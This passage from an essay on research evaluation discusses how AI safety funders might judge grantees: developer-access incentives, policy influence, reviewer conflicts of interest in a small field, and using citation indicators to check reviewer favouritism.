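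This still doesn't establish that Apollo's advice changed the final model, since Anthropic was also doing its own testing and improvement. A group needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so a funder who rewards access may encourage groups to be gentle with the companies whose models they test. If a developer stops inviting a group, the group could be incompetent or too honest, and the funder would have to ask both sides to find out why.

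Policy influence raises a similar difficulty. The REF counts expert advice to a government as impact only if the advice, or the researcher's appointment as an adviser, drew materially on the university's research. Without that condition, the credit would go to whoever had the best contacts. A safety funder could ask the group to identify the research behind each recommendation, then ask an official whether the recommendation affected the decision. These checks would not show whether the resulting policy was a good one.

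The errors a group finds in other people's work deserve more attention than they usually get. A group that spends three months showing that a popular safety technique doesn't work can save other teams years, though its paper may get fewer citations than the original. A reviewer can estimate the value of such a result by asking who was relying on the technique and what they did afterwards. Simply counting errors would reward groups for checking the weakest papers.

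### When the reviewers know the applicants

The procedure needs experts who are competent and reasonably impartial. They are hard to find in AI safety because the field is small and many people in it have worked together, lived in the same cities or received money from the same donors. In the case of the AI Safety Camp assessment, for example, Yagudin and Arb's other director had both attended the camp, and the assessment names one of Arb's co-founders as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Holton and Yagudin disclosed the connection, and Holton investigated independently, but a complete outsider would have inspired more confidence.

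Complete outsiders are hard to find. Suppose 40 people are qualified to review work on AI control, and each has a 10% chance of a close tie to any given applicant. For a single application, about 36 of them would have no tie. For a round of 30 applications, if ties are independent, each reviewer has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of having no tie to any applicant, so only one or two of the 40 would be expected to qualify. A funder therefore can't expect to assemble a neutral panel for the whole round, but it can excuse reviewers from individual applications, as the REF does.

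Excusing reviewers from grading a friend's application doesn't completely remove the conflict of interest. All the applicants compete for the same money, so a reviewer can still help a friend by marking down the others. A funder can check for this by comparing each reviewer's grades with the grades others gave the same applications.

Disagreements about research agendas may be a bigger problem than friendship, because a sceptical reviewer can mark down every group with a given agenda in good faith. It helps to ask reviewers for two grades, one for how well the group has achieved its aim and one for how much that aim matters. If reviewers agree on the first and disagree on the second, the funder knows that they disagree about strategy rather than the group's competence.

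The experts' judgments are also hard to check, because nobody can yet observe whether a safety group reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe may not be possible yet, and if it never happens, any number of groups could claim the credit. Reviewers can therefore be wrong for years without finding out. A partial remedy is to have them predict observable events, such as whether a developer will adopt a group's test within 18 months. A reviewer whose predictions mostly come true has shown some understanding of the field, though not necessarily of what would reduce risk.

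Excluding every reviewer with a connection to the group would also exclude some expertise. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were more biased about projects close to their own work, but they were also better at judging the quality of those projects, and the extra knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. A safety funder who used only strangers might therefore get fairer reviews but make worse decisions. However, the medical research community is much larger than AI safety, and the balance could be different in a field where reviewers and applicants are often friends.

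### Indicators as a check on favouritism

Bibliometricians can reasonably reply that if experts may favour their friends, an outside measure could help check that bias. Hicks and colleagues themselves say that metrics can challenge bias in peer review. An analyst can compile a rough citation record for a small group in a day or two, and it may reflect the work of thousands of researchers who have never met the funder. Li's study relied on such a measure, using later citations to determine which projects had been good.

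The argument works well when indicators are used to find groups that reviewers have overlooked. A team from a country with no safety community may not know any of the reviewers, but one very highly cited paper should earn its application a careful reading. A low score is a poor reason to reject a group, since the REF 2014 panels gave top grades to many papers with ordinary citation counts. A funder who uses indicators only to choose additional applications to read gets most of the benefit and does little harm.

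Indicators can also prompt useful questions. If reviewers call a group's method the most important in the field, but nobody outside the group's circle has cited or used it in four years, the funder should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as that the work is confidential or that only two companies could use it, but the reviewers should have to give that reason, preferably in writing.

The reply fails when a funder wants to use citations to overrule reviewers on a single small group. A score based on a dozen papers is too uncertain, and it leaves out most reports and all private work. Citations may also reflect the same friendships as the reviews, so an analyst who wants an outside opinion should separately count citations from outside the safety community.

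Indicators are more informative about a funder's decisions as a whole. Suppose a funder has 15 grantees with close ties to its reviewers and 15 without, and each has written 12 papers. If the reviewers had held the connected groups to a lower standard, we would expect those groups' work to be weaker on average. With 180 papers on each side, the log-based citation score described earlier could detect a difference of about 30% in typical citations. If the scores of papers from the same group have a correlation of 0.1, the difference would have to be closer to 45% to be detected.

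A gap of that size could have an innocent explanation, such as the connected groups working on less popular topics or writing more private reports. But the gap would be a good reason to have reviewers from outside the community assess a sample of both sets of grants, without telling them which groups had the ties.
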